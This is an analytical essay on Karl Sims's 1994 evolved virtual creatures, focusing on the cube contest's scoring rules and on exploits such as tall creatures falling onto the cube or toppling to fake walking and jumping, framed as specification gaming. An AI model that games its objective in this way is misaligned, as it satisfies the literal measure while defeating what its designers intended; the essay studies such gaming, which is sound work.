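# Exploits found by evolved virtual creatures competing for a cube

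## The 1994 experiments and how the creatures evolved

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, published two papers on virtual creatures, which are simulated bodies of jointed rectangular blocks, each with a network that controls its joints. Artificial evolution produced both the bodies and the networks. One paper covers a contest in which two creatures had eight simulated seconds to gain control of a cube lying between them. The other covers creatures that the program tested alone on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. Some creatures scored well in ways Sims had not wanted, such as toppling over instead of walking, and later became stock examples of how an automated search can meet a stated goal without doing what was intended. Most of the well-known examples come from the runs without a cube. The one similar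 exploit in the contest was falling onto the cube, which Sims took steps to prevent.

Sims studied life sciences at MIT and computer graphics at the MIT Media Lab before he joined Thinking Machines as artist-in-residence in 1990. The company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built parallel computers called Connection Machines. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1994, a month after both papers appeared.

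Sims (1994) presented the cube contest in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behaviour by Competition* at Artificial Life IV, a conference held at MIT on 6–8 July. He published the single-task runs the same month in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, in the proceedings of SIGGRAPH, the annual computer graphics conference. That paper addressed the difficulty animators have in building and controlling a virtual world rich enough to look real. It mentions competition between creatures only as a suggestion for future work. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video with a web page, presented both sets of runs to the public together. It showed swimmers, walkers, jumpers, followers and competitors one after another, which may have made it easier for later writers to treat the two sets as one.

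The two sets of experiments differed in how they measured a creature's fitness, the number that determines whether it survives and how many offspring it has. In the single-task runs, the program applied a fixed measure to one creature at a time, such as how fast it swam. In the contest, a creature's fitness depended on an opponent, and the opponents were evolving too, an arrangement called coevolution. Sims contrasted this with optimization, which looks for the highest value of a fixed measure, and he hoped that competition would yield more complex creatures and more interesting behaviour than optimization alone. Craig Reynolds also used coevolution, to evolve vehicles that played tag against each other. His paper, *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, appeared in the same volume and cited Sims's paper as related work.

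A trick for cheating a fixed measure keeps working until the experimenter changes the measure, but one that beats an opponent may stop working once the opponents adapt.

### Bodies and control networks

Each creature begins as a genotype, a coded set of growth instructions. The program uses it to build the phenotype, the body that it then tests. Sims's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. A node specifies a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far the joint can move before springs push it back. The seven joint types range from rigid to spherical. A connection specifies the next block's position on the parent's surface, its angle and scale, and whether it is a mirror image. The program starts at a root node and follows the connections, adding blocks as it goes.

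A node can connect to itself, and two connections can lead to the same node, so one node can describe several body parts. If the root node describes a torso and has two connections to a leg node, one of them mirrored, the program grows a torso with a symmetrical pair of legs. If the leg node also connects to itself, with a limit of three repetitions, each leg becomes a chain of three segments. A single mutation that increases the length stored in the leg node then lengthens all six segments.

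The control network takes in signals from three types of sensor:

- Joint-angle sensors give the current position of each joint.
- Contact sensors, one for each face of each block, read 1.0 when the face touches something and −1.0 when it does not. They make no distinction between touching the ground and touching another part of the same body.
- Photosensors give the direction of a light source relative to the block that carries them. Sims did not simulate shadows, so a photosensor keeps working even when something stands in the way.

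In the contest, Sims used two colours of light, one shining from the cube and the other from the opponent's centre of mass, so that creatures could evolve sensors that in effect detected the cube or the opponent.

Neurons connect the sensors to the joints. Each neuron takes up to three inputs, multiplies them by weights and applies one of 23 functions. Some functions do simple arithmetic, others make comparisons, and a few have memory. Two are oscillators, whose output rises and falls even when the input stays constant, so a creature can paddle or shuffle rhythmically without sensing anything. When the program copies a block, it also copies the block's neurons, so a second leg has its own working controller. A separate group of neurons belongs to no block and can coordinate the whole body.

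The network's outputs act as forces or torques at the joints. Sims capped each one in proportion to the largest cross-sectional area of the two blocks the joint connects, much as a thicker muscle pulls harder. But mass grows with volume, so a creature that doubles in every dimension becomes eight times as heavy and only four times as strong. A large creature therefore has to move differently from a small one of the same shape.

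Sims noted that an evolved network can be hard to understand and that some of its components may do nothing. He considered it a benefit of artificial evolution that nobody has to understand the result. However, an exploit is not obvious from the genotype, so somebody has to watch the creature move to find it.

### One generation

A run typically had a population of 300 creatures. The first generation came from randomly generated graphs or, in a few cases, from a creature saved from an earlier run. Before testing, the program gave zero fitness to creatures with too many parts and to those whose blocks stayed stuck inside one another. It then placed each remaining creature in the simulated world and measured its fitness, either against an opponent in the contest or alone in the single-task runs.

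The top fifth of the creatures survived, so in a population of 300, 60 survived and their offspring filled the other 240 places. Each survivor's number of offspring was proportional to its fitness score. The survivors then faced the next test alongside their offspring.

The program chose a method of reproduction at random for each offspring:

| Method | Share of offspring | What the program does |
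|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | 40% | Copies one parent's graph and alters the copy |
| Crossover | 30% | Lines up the nodes of two parents and copies from the first, switching to the other parent at one or more points |
| Grafting | 30% | Redirects a connection in one parent's graph to a node in the other's, so that a piece of the second body grows from the first |

Mutation could change any number in the graph, such as a block's width or a neuron's weight, and small changes were more likely than large ones. It could also add nodes, redirect connections, and add or remove connections between blocks. Sims scaled the mutation rate to the size of the graph so that each mutated graph changed in at least one place on average. Offspring of two parents also sometimes mutated, at a lower rate.

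After the initial checks on the body, nothing in this loop examines how a creature got its score. A creature that uses a trick has as many offspring as one that gets the same score with a graceful gait. Sims noted that a population of interbreeding creatures often converges toward a single type, so a trick that scores well can come to dominate a whole run.

Sims ran the experiments on a Connection Machine CM-5, where one processor held the population and sent creatures to the others for testing. With 32 processors, 100 generations of 300 creatures took about four hours in the contest and about three in the single-task runs. A person would need more than 80 hours to watch all 30,000 creatures for ten simulated seconds each, roughly the time Sims allowed in the single-task runs. He wrote that observing every trial would take too much patience. He ran many separate evolutions and inspected the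 most successful creatures from each, so he would tend to notice an exploit late, when the creature using it was already among the most successful.

### Rule exploits and simulator exploits

Sims did not use the phrase "specification gaming" in 1994. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

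The creature stories describe two kinds of exploit. A rule exploit takes advantage of the scoring rule or the starting conditions while the simulated physics works as intended. For example, a hypothetical creature scored on how far its foremost point travels might unfold a long arm and stay where it is. A simulator exploit uses an error in the simulated physics. A hypothetical creature that has to get past a wall might go straight through it because the program checks for collisions too rarely to detect the contact.

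One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the behaviour would still work in a perfect simulator. A tall body that falls forward would move forward in the real world too, so better physics would not remove the trick, and the experimenter has to change the score or the start of the test. A creature that passes through a wall relies on a simulator error, so correcting the code stops it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) sorts a large collection of such anecdotes along similar lines. Its "misspecified fitness functions" correspond to rule exploits, and its "unintended debugging" to simulator exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same researchers, likewise separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. It describes these categories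 as somewhat overlapping.

The two kinds of exploit can overlap, as one of the 2018 anecdotes shows. A team used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a physicist's energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues classified this as a misspecified fitness function, but the fault was in the physics model, which had no rule against it. The two kinds are hard to separate when the physics model is itself the score. They are mostly distinct in Sims's experiments because he computed the score from positions and speeds supplied by a separate physics program.

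One could also dispute whether a simulator exploit is specification gaming. If the specification is only the scoring rule, a bug in the physics is not a flaw in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. Their example is a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that its designer specified the task wrongly by assuming something false about the simulator. The broader usage is more convenient here because one term can cover both sets of stories, provided one keeps track of which kind each story is.

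It is harder to judge whether an unexpected success counts as gaming or as a good idea. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it. The answer depends on what the designer wanted, which is fairly clear for a swimming test. It is less clear for the cube contest because Sims hoped for strategies he had not thought of, so what he wrote about his intentions is part of the evidence.

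### The sources for the stories

Sims's two 1994 papers are the oldest sources, written close to the events, but they cover cheating only briefly. He explained what he did to stop creatures from benefiting from a fall, and he warned in both papers that evolving creatures will find and exploit any error in the physics that leaks energy. He did not describe a particular creature that had done so. His web page links to a reel of "bloopers", outtakes in which creatures had found unexpected ways of cheating, and to a 1994 television programme with further footage.

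The second layer is the 2018 collection, which has Sims among its many co-authors. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to researchers' mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories, which they present as first-hand and fact-checked. The collection supplies the detail about how creatures fell over in the walking runs, twitched small body parts in the swimming runs and struck themselves in the jumping runs. Sims's co-authorship gives these accounts authority, but they are recollections from 24 years later, and the text tells them in the third person, so a reader cannot separate Sims's words from the editing. In the sequel, Dharna and colleagues avoided this problem by putting contributors' words in block quotations.

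The third layer is everything other people have written about the creatures, from Reynolds's two or three sentences in 1994 to the lists of examples that AI safety researchers began to compile much later. Lehman and colleagues warned that such stories had passed between researchers by word of mouth, which is prone to error and loss. An account by someone who neither took part in the runs nor drew on Sims's papers, footage or recollections is good evidence of how people told the story but poor evidence of what the creatures did.

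## The contest rules and what they reward

Sims placed the cube in the middle of flat ground, with one creature on each side. He rotated the second creature 180 degrees, so the cube is in the same direction for a creature whichever side it starts on. Sims wanted to stop creatures from simply falling onto the cube, so they start behind sloping planes that keep tall bodies further back, and the program lets each body settle under gravity beforehand. The program then switches on the control networks and simulates both bodies, the cube and the ground for eight seconds. No rule stops a creature from pushing its rival, climbing over it or carrying off the cube.

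The winner is the creature with the most control over the cube when time runs out. Control is hard to measure, so Sims mainly used the shortest distance from a creature's surface to the centre of the cube. A creature that stretches one thin arm to the cube therefore counts as being as close as one that brings its whole body there. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, re-created the contest but measured from the centre of the creature's root block, from which the rest of the body grows. In their version, stretching out an arm doesn't help unless the root block also moves closer to the cube.

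### The scoring formula

If d₁ and d₂ are the two creatures' final distances, their scores are:

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

f₂ = 1 + (d₁ − d₂)/(d₁ + d₂)

Creatures that finish equally close score 1.0 each. Writing the 1 as (d₁ + d₂)/(d₁ + d₂) and adding the fractions gives a simpler form:

f₁ = 2d₂/(d₁ + d₂)

f₂ = 2d₁/(d₁ + d₂)

The two scores always sum to 2 and depend only on the ratio of the creatures' distances from the cube's centre. If the first creature finishes 0.5 units away and the second finishes 2 units away, the first scores 2 × 2/2.5 = 1.6 and the second scores 2 × 0.5/2.5 = 0.4. They would get the same scores at distances of 5 and 20, so a creature can win by a wide margin without coming near the cube, as long as its rival is much farther away. This is useful early in a run, when perhaps no creature can reach the cube, because a creature that moves slightly towards it still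 scores higher than one that stays put.

Sims used a graded score because he wanted creatures to win by the largest possible margin. Since the number of offspring is proportional to fitness, a survivor with a score of 1.6 has twice as many offspring as one with 0.8.

A creature can raise its score by reducing its own distance from the cube or by increasing its rival's. Differentiating the formula shows that the losing creature's score in the example changes at a rate of −2d₁/(d₁ + d₂)² = −0.16 with its own distance and 2d₂/(d₁ + d₂)² = 0.64 with its rival's. For a small movement, the loser therefore gains four times as much per unit of distance from driving its rival away as from approaching the cube.

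The reverse is true for the winner, which gains 0.64 per unit from moving closer to the cube and 0.16 from pushing its rival further away. Both creatures therefore gain most by changing the winner's distance, because a small change in the shorter distance alters the ratio more. When the distances are equal, moving closer and pushing the rival away are worth the same.

These rates apply only to small movements. If the loser pushes its rival from 0.5 to 1 unit from the cube, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.67. To gain as much by approaching, it would have to move a full unit closer, from 2 units to 1. The formula also leaves out effort. A creature usually has to get near its rival before it can push it, and it may not be strong enough to move a heavier body. It can also move the cube, which changes both distances at once. If it drags the cube away from its rival, its own distance stays short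 while the rival's grows.

Miconi and Channon's re-creation shows that the four-to-one advantage comes from Sims's choice of formula. They scored each contest by the difference between the two distances, so a unit of approach and a unit of shoving are always worth the same. Their rule also treats final distances of 0.5 and 2 the same as distances of 10 and 11.5, because the gap is 1.5 in both cases. Under Sims's formula, the winner scores 1.6 in the first case and 1.07 in the second.

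Both versions reward a creature for keeping its rival away. Sims intended this in his version, writing that the score "gives points for keeping the opponent away" as well as encouraging creatures to reach the cube. The creatures that later evolved to shove their rivals or cover the cube were therefore earning points in a way he had provided for. Shoving doesn't defeat the purpose of the contest, though it might look like cheating to a reader who knows only that the creatures were competing for a cube.

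### Credit for surrounding the cube

Two creatures that have both reached the cube often tie on distance. For example, if the cube is one unit wide and each creature touches the middle of a face, both finish 0.5 units from its centre. Sims wanted the creature that surrounded the cube more to win. To approximate this, the program checks whether a creature is touching the cube on the side opposite the creature's centre of mass. If so, it reduces that creature's distance before calculating the scores.

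Sims did not give the size of the reduction. A reduction of 0.1 units would turn the tie into a win by 1.11 to 0.89 for the creature that earned it. The adjustment works because he measured to the cube's centre. If he had measured to its surface, a creature touching the cube would already have a distance of zero, and any reduction would make that distance negative.

Touching the far side of the cube is only a rough sign that a creature has surrounded it. A body wrapped around the cube qualifies, but so does one that hooks a single narrow block over the top. A compact creature pressed against the near face gets no credit, even if its rival cannot dislodge it. The rule therefore favours long limbs. The hook is arguably not a cheat, though, because a creature that has hooked the cube can often pull it along and so has some control over it.

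### What the score ignores

The program measures the distances only once, when the contest ends. A creature that holds the cube for seven seconds and then loses it gets no credit for that time. Arriving late is not penalized in itself, although a slow creature may find that its rival has already taken the cube or blocked the way. Reynolds's *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* instead scored vehicles throughout a game in which one is "it" and chases the other. A vehicle's score for each game was the share of 25 time steps that it spent not being "it".

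The formula gives crawling, rolling, falling and unfolding an arm the same score if they leave the creature at the same distance from the cube, and it doesn't penalize energy use. Sims discouraged falling by changing how the creatures started and kept the formula the same.

The cube always starts in the same place, and a given creature always starts at the same distance from it and facing the same way. The creature can therefore succeed with a fixed sequence of movements, without using its light sensors, unless the opponent interferes. Reynolds made such routines less reliable by giving both vehicles random positions and headings before every game. He estimated that an evader that drove straight ahead would still escape between a quarter and half of the time. But each player's fitness was an average over 24 games, four against each of six opponents, so a single lucky start had little effect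 on the result. The extra games took more computing time, which was a bigger problem for Sims because he had to simulate jointed bodies and collisions.

To save computing time, Sims's program stops a contest and scores it immediately if neither creature moves for a full second. A creature that waits before lunging may lose its chance if its rival is also still. One that has reached the cube first can secure its lead by staying still, provided the rival does the same. Sims did not report any creature that took advantage of this rule.

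The other measure could eliminate a creature regardless of how well it had competed. Some contests took longer to compute than others, depending on how complex the creatures were and how they tried to move. To keep processors from sitting idle while the last contests ran, Sims stopped the slowest few simulations in each generation and gave those creatures a fitness of zero. The scoring formula cannot produce a zero, because neither distance is ever zero, so a creature stopped while winning would score lower than one that lost badly.

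In effect, this favored creatures that took less computation to simulate. It probably put creatures with many joints or violent movements at a disadvantage, since the program took shorter time steps when its estimated errors grew or when blocks sank too far into each other. The effect may have been small if it reached only a few creatures in each generation, but it could remove a creature for reasons unrelated to the cube.

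### Choosing the opponents

A creature's score also depends on which opponent it meets. Sims considered several ways of pairing creatures, which differ greatly in how much computation they require. The table compares them for a single species of 300 creatures. The row for several random opponents uses six, the number Reynolds chose.

| Pairing scheme | Contests per generation | Opponents per creature | Main drawback |
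|---|---|---|---|
| All against all | 44,850 | 299 | Very slow |
| Several random opponents | Up to 1,800 | 6 or more | Slower than the schemes below, with some luck remaining |
| Knockout tournament | 299 | Up to 9 | A good creature may meet a better one in the first round |
| All-versus-best | 299 | 1, except for the champion | Scores depend on a single champion |
| Single random pairs | 150 | 1 | Scores depend heavily on luck |

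In the all-against-all scheme, each of the 300 creatures meets the 299 others. Each contest involves two creatures, so the total is 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 contests. In the all-versus-best scheme, the highest scorer of the previous generation meets each of the other 299 creatures once. All against all therefore needs 150 times as many contests, so a run that took four hours with all-versus-best pairing would take 600 hours, or 25 days.

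Pairing creatures at random for a single contest takes the least computation, but a mediocre creature can get a high score by meeting a poor opponent. A tournament identifies one winner efficiently but ranks the rest less fairly, because their results depend on the draw. It is also awkward to use when there are two species and creatures compete only against the other species. All-versus-best pairing tests every creature against the same opponent, which has already proved competent.

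Sims tried several of these schemes with one and two species and judged the results subjectively. He thought all-versus-best pairing gave the most interesting results and that having more than one species tended to produce more interesting interactions. He then used all-versus-best pairing in many separate runs. Most of these had two species, and each creature competed against the champion of the other species.

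Sims had no simple overall measure for comparing the pairing schemes. A score of 1.6 may mean that a creature is good or that its opponent is poor, and the two scores in a contest average 1.0 no matter how skilful the creatures become. His preference for all-versus-best pairing is reasonable for a project that aimed at varied and interesting behaviour, but it does not show that this scheme produces the strongest competitors.

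In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon pointed out that one advantage of Sims's scheme is that it compares each creature with others of its own species, all tested against a common opponent. Suppose the champion of the other species always finishes 0.5 units from the cube, while three challengers finish 4, 3 and 2 units away. All three lose, but they score 0.22, 0.29 and 0.40, so selection can still favour the one that came closest. If only wins and losses counted, all three would score the same. When Miconi and Channon first tried a method of their own that counted defeats by the other species, one species often became good enough to beat every opponent, and the losing species then evolved at random.

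The scheme's main weakness is that the test can change abruptly. Sims noted that a new champion may use a completely different strategy, so a body that scored well in one generation may do badly in the next. Luck can also decide who becomes champion. In their re-creation, Miconi and Channon saw creatures become champion through an action that usually failed, such as just managing to scrape the cube away. The entire opposing species then had to compete against a creature that might never repeat its success.

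One remedy is to test creatures against earlier champions as well, a method known as a hall of fame. Miconi and Channon describe a predator-and-prey experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano that compared this method with pairing like Sims's. The hall of fame made progress within a run steadier, and newer individuals were better at beating their own ancestors' opponents. In some circumstances, however, they lost to individuals that had evolved without it.

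Sims's scheme rewards a creature for beating one particular opponent, once, from a known starting position. A strategy that would fail against most other creatures can therefore reach the top of the population. This follows from the contest rules and requires no error in the physics, though it may be undesirable if the aim is a good all-round competitor.

### How much of the specification Sims controlled

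The creatures' opponents were also evolving, so Sims may not have fully specified what the creatures had to do. Thomas Ray, a biologist who built Tierra, a simulation of evolving computer programs, thought the contest left much of this open. Ray (1996) observed in *Coevolution* that traditional genetic algorithms score each candidate in isolation. Of the systems he had considered up to that point, Sims's contest was the first in which members of the evolving populations interacted directly.

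*Karl Sims* (Ray, 1996), a page on the virtual creatures, describes the contest as a "loosening" of the fitness function. Because each creature's opponent was also evolving, Ray concluded that a large part of the fitness function lay outside the specification and that the system had a significant element of natural selection. A later version, *Karl Sims* (Ray, 1997), adds that this gave evolution more room for creativity.

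Ray saw this as a matter of degree. *Collaborating with Evolution* (Ray, 1997) describes a range between two extremes, from a person specifying the whole design and evolution filling in the details to a person supplying only the raw materials. Ray also applied the idea of loosening to Sims's earlier work on evolving pictures, in which a user chose the parents of each new generation by eye. The user's criteria could change from one generation to the next, as Ray (1996) noted.

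The comparison with the pictures shows a problem with Ray's account of the contest. A person choosing pictures can prefer red in one generation and spirals in the next, but the contest's formula stays the same throughout the run, and the opponent affects only the distances that go into it. A creature that finishes 0.5 units from the cube scores 1.6 if its rival is 2 units away and 1.0 if its rival is also at 0.5. Its fitness therefore depends on its opponent, as Ray argued, and nobody could calculate it from the formula and the creature's body alone. But against any opponent, a creature's score rises if it finishes closer to the cube and falls if its rival does. A new opponent can make a particular way of reaching the cube useless, but the program still scores creatures only on the final distances and the far-side credit.

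In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) argued that artificial selection can select only for what somebody has specified, so anything new must come from interactions within the system. They used Ray's term "partial natural selection" for cases in which these interactions matter about as much as the artificial fitness function. One of their examples is a simulated world with two food-growing areas whose seasons alternated. Without anyone specifying either behaviour, some of the evolving programs stayed in one area, while others travelled between the two and arrived in time for each summer.

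In the cube contest, as in that world, a strategy's success depends partly on the opponents. But in the simulated world, a program reproduced when it had gathered enough food and died when its strength fell too low, whereas in Sims's runs the computer decided survival and reproduction by score. In the runs with two species, it also held the size of each species constant, so a species that lost every contest could not die out. Miconi and Channon pointed out that under this arrangement a creature competes for survival only with members of its own species, and the opponent serves only as the test.

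Ventrella described Sims's creatures in terms opposite to Ray's. His *Sexual Swimmers* project evolved two-dimensional figures that found their own mates, so fitness was simply reproduction. *Sexual Swimmers* contrasts them with Sims's creatures, which evolved under "objective functions determined by design". This description clearly fits the single-task runs, and it also fits the contest if the objective is the scoring formula, although it leaves out the opponents' role.

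Ray's reading is more convincing if "specification" includes the test conditions, which is close to the broad sense Krakovna and colleagues give the word. Sims wrote the scoring rule, the starting positions and the pairing method, but the opponents evolved. A strategy could therefore surprise him by countering an opponent he had not foreseen, while still scoring exactly as he had planned.

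## Falling onto the cube and the changes made to prevent it

A tall creature standing near the cube can reach it by toppling over so that its upper end lands on or beside the cube. Sims called this the "inelegant strategy of simply falling over onto the cube" and tried to prevent it by changing how the contest started.

Falling is an effective strategy because the score has no penalty for size, and a single mutation can make a creature much taller. Walking requires limbs and a network that moves them in a workable rhythm, and some of Sims's species took many generations to reach the cube by any method. A creature that toppled the right way could therefore do very well early in a run. If two creatures start equally far from the cube and one halves its distance by falling while the other stays put, the one that fell scores 1.33, compared with 1.0 if neither had moved.

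A taller creature can also reach farther by falling, because Sims measured distance from the nearest point on a creature's surface. If a thin creature 1.5 units tall stands 2 units from the cube's centre and falls toward it, its tip ends up 0.5 units from the centre, though its foot hasn't moved.

The fall is also quick. A uniform rigid rod two metres tall, pivoting on its foot under Earth gravity, lands in about 1.3 seconds if it starts five degrees from the vertical, and in about 1.9 seconds if it starts one degree from it. The time grows with the square root of the height, so a rod tilted five degrees would have to be about 70 metres tall to take the full eight seconds to fall. These figures are only illustrative because Sims did not give his creatures' sizes in metres, but they suggest that a falling creature could easily beat a crawling one to the cube.

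### The sloping starting zones

Each creature starts under a plane that slopes up from the ground, with its low edge nearest the cube. The program wedges the creature into this space until its body touches both the ground and the plane, so taller creatures have to start further from the cube.

The effect depends on the plane's angle, which Sims did not state in the text of his paper. The calculation that follows is a reconstruction, not his own. Let the plane meet the ground at a distance s from the cube's centre and rise at an angle a. At a distance x behind that line, the plane is x tan a above the ground. A thin upright creature of height h touches it where x tan a = h, which gives x = h cot a. Its foot therefore starts at s + h cot a from the cube. If it falls straight towards the cube, its tip lands one full height closer:

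tip distance = s + h cot a − h = s + h(cot a − 1)

At 45 degrees, cot a equals 1 and the tip lands at s, however tall the creature is. At shallower angles, a tall creature's tip lands further from the cube than a short one's. At steeper angles, height still helps, but less than it would if every creature started at the same distance. The table shows where the tip lands when s is 2 units.

| Angle of the plane | Height 0.5 | Height 1 | Height 1.5 |
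|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.37 | 2.73 | 3.10 |
| 45° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60° | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| 90° (an upright wall) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A plane at 45 degrees or less therefore removes the advantage of height in a simple fall, but a creature can still get closer to the cube by moving as it falls. Unfolding an arm towards the cube on the way down brings it closer by the length of the arm. A creature that keeps rolling and flips end over end can reach two heights from where its foot started, so the plane would have to be at about 27 degrees or less to cancel that gain as well.

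The plane also disadvantages tall creatures, even those that never fall. At 45 degrees, with s at 2 units, a creature 0.5 units tall starts 2.5 units from the cube and one 2 units tall starts 4 units away. If neither moves, the short one wins by 1.23 to 0.77. A long-legged creature starts as far back as a tower of the same height, so it has further to walk than a shorter creature.

### Relaxation

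Before placing a creature in its starting zone, the program simulated gravity on its body until it settled into what Sims called a "stable minimum state". The control network was still off, so no muscle forces held the body up. A tower of blocks with loose joints folds under its own weight during this stage, so it has little height to fall from when the contest starts.

A stiff tower may not collapse, because a body settles in the nearest position from which it cannot drop further without first rising, and this need not be the lowest position it could reach. For example, a solid block two metres tall and 20 centimetres thick, standing on its end, returns upright after any tilt of less than 5.7 degrees, so the relaxation stage leaves it standing. Tipping it over requires raising its centre of mass by only about half a centimetre, after which the centre of mass drops by 90 centimetres.

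A single block has no joints and cannot push itself. But a tower with a small block hinged to its foot, or an arm that swings at the top, might tip itself over once the contest begins and its muscles start working. With relaxation, falling therefore requires a single well-aimed twitch instead of no control at all. That is harder to evolve, but the added difficulty is small compared with that of evolving to walk.

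Relaxation deals mainly with limp or unbalanced bodies, and the sloping plane deals with the rigid, balanced ones that are still standing afterwards. Because the program relaxes a body before wedging it under the plane, a floppy creature that has collapsed into a low heap can start close to the cube, even if it can later stretch out to a great length.

### Falling in the walking runs

Falling was also a problem in the single-task runs, where there is better evidence that it happened. In 1994 Sims wrote only that in land environments it "can be necessary" to stop creatures from reaching high speeds by falling over. Lehman and colleagues, with Sims as a co-author, later reported that creatures in the early walking runs evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over when the test began. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Neither 1994 paper mentions the somersaults.

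The program scored walkers on their average speed across the ground during a test of about ten seconds. A thin tower that falls flat moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height. Over ten seconds, a two-metre tower would average 0.1 metres per second and a four-metre tower 0.2, without taking a step. In the walking runs, more height kept raising the score, up to whatever limits the program set on a body's size. In the contest, however, a tower that was tall enough to reach the cube gained little from extra height.

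Sims's fix for the walking runs was to first run the simulation without muscle forces or friction until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum. Two legs leaning against each other can stand on rough ground even if the joint between them is loose, but on a frictionless floor their feet slide apart and the body sinks. A rigid tower on a flat base could still stay standing. Sims did not mention turning off friction when he described relaxation for the contest, so the two versions may have differed.

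The walkers Sims described after making this change shuffled, crawled, hopped or rocked along, and he did not list any that just fell. The narration of his 1994 film, transcribed on the education website Complexity Explorer, describes a hopping creature with protrusions on its arms that seem to keep it from tipping over.

The walking runs had no sloping plane, yet relaxation seems to have been enough, probably because the score rewarded speed over the whole test. A tower still standing after relaxation could fall only once, while a creature with even a clumsy shuffle kept moving for the full ten seconds. In the cube contest, by contrast, a single movement was enough if it ended at the cube.

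Other programmers who bred simulated bodies to move also had trouble with falling. *Genetic Robots*, a web page about one programmer's simulation, describes scoring robots on how well they crossed a room. This score produced "one tall stick that fell over", and the programmer then changed it.

Changing the score can also create a new way to fall. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator and tried to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but some scored well by being tall towers that never moved.

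Krcah then scored each creature by how far its originally lowest block got from the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. These creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. Because the foot was the block he was measuring, they got high scores without jumping.

Sims's jumping measure used the height of the creature's lowest part. If he meant whichever part was lowest at each moment, the pole's trick would have failed, because the head would have become the lowest part as it came down. Krcah's experience also suggests why Sims might have preferred to change the start of the test. If creatures begin without height to fall from, any scoring rule has less to reward by mistake.

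### Creatures that still fell

Sims's changes discouraged falling but did not end it. He listed several ways the evolved creatures reached the cube, including crawling, rolling and walking, and wrote that some "reached out while falling forward to land on top of it". He did not report how many creatures did this or how tall they were, and none of the winning creatures he then described individually used falling.

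It is debatable whether these creatures were still exploiting the start of the contest. They did nothing wrong under the rule Sims gave the public, which was that the creature closest to the cube at the end wins, according to Complexity Explorer's transcript of the film's narration. In the contest paper, Sims objected specifically to strategies that use "only potential energy", the energy a body has because of its height, but a creature that stretches out an arm as it falls also uses its muscles. Sims listed this method without any sign of disapproval.

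The objection is that muscles may have contributed very little. After relaxation, every fall needs a push, so the presence of a muscle force does not show much. In the example of the two-metre block, the push raises the centre of mass by half a centimetre, and it then falls 180 times as far under gravity. A creature like that would only technically meet Sims's description of an acceptable strategy.

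A better test is how the creature gained its height. A creature that rose from a low position after the contest began and then threw itself forward supplied the energy itself, while one that stood rigid through relaxation and then tipped over still got most of its energy from its starting height. Sims's one-line description fits either case.

The starting zones suggest that it was a lunge, provided the plane's angle was 45 degrees or less. At those angles, falling alone would not bring the creature's tip any closer to the cube than the foot of the plane, so the creature had to cover the remaining distance by reaching, rolling or moving before it fell. If the plane was steeper, a very tall creature could still have covered much of the distance by falling, and the old exploit would still have worked, though less well.

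### Whether towers evolved in the contest

Creatures probably evolved to topple onto the cube in early versions of the contest, but Sims did not say so in the paper. He wrote that the starting zones help prevent the strategy and that relaxation further discourages it. He did not describe a run in which it took over, give a number of runs or show a creature doing it. His wording could describe either a problem he saw in testing or one he foresaw and designed out.

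There is good reason to think Sims might have foreseen that creatures would fall onto the cube. The SIGGRAPH paper leaves competition to future work, which suggests that at least some of the single-task runs came before the contest. If so, he had already seen walkers fall over to gain speed, and could have added relaxation to the contest as a precaution.

The sloping plane is harder to explain that way, because he had not needed it for walking and it solves a problem specific to the cube. He may have worked out that rigid towers would stay upright through relaxation, but he may equally have seen them do it. Simpler fallers would probably also have appeared without the two measures, since some creatures went on falling with both in place, and tall, toppling bodies evolved easily in the walking runs and in the other programmers' simulations.

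Hayles, a literary scholar, later stated as fact in *The Power of Simulation* that creatures in the competitions became exceptionally tall and fell on the cube before their opponents could reach it. She had watched Sims's film, but for this claim she cited only the page of the contest paper on which he explains the starting zones, and her notes mention no interview with him. She also wrote that Sims limited the creatures' height, although he only moved tall creatures back, as she had explained earlier in the essay. Her account therefore looks like an interpretation of what he wrote on that page, and it adds no independent evidence that such creatures existed.

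Other accounts don't settle the matter. Witham (1997), in *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, a message to a mailing list, recalled the contest as a two-player game of grappling for a hockey puck. He mentioned creatures that exploited a physics bug but none that fell. Sims discussed the virtual creatures in an interview for Le Random's *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (2025) but did not mention falling or any other kind of cheating. Neither omission means much, since the message is only a few paragraphs long and the interview is mostly about art and technology. Lehman and colleagues' omission means more, because they were collecting exactly this kind of story with Sims's help. Their account of falling concerns the walking runs and does not mention the cube, though they may have chosen the walking version because it had better pictures.

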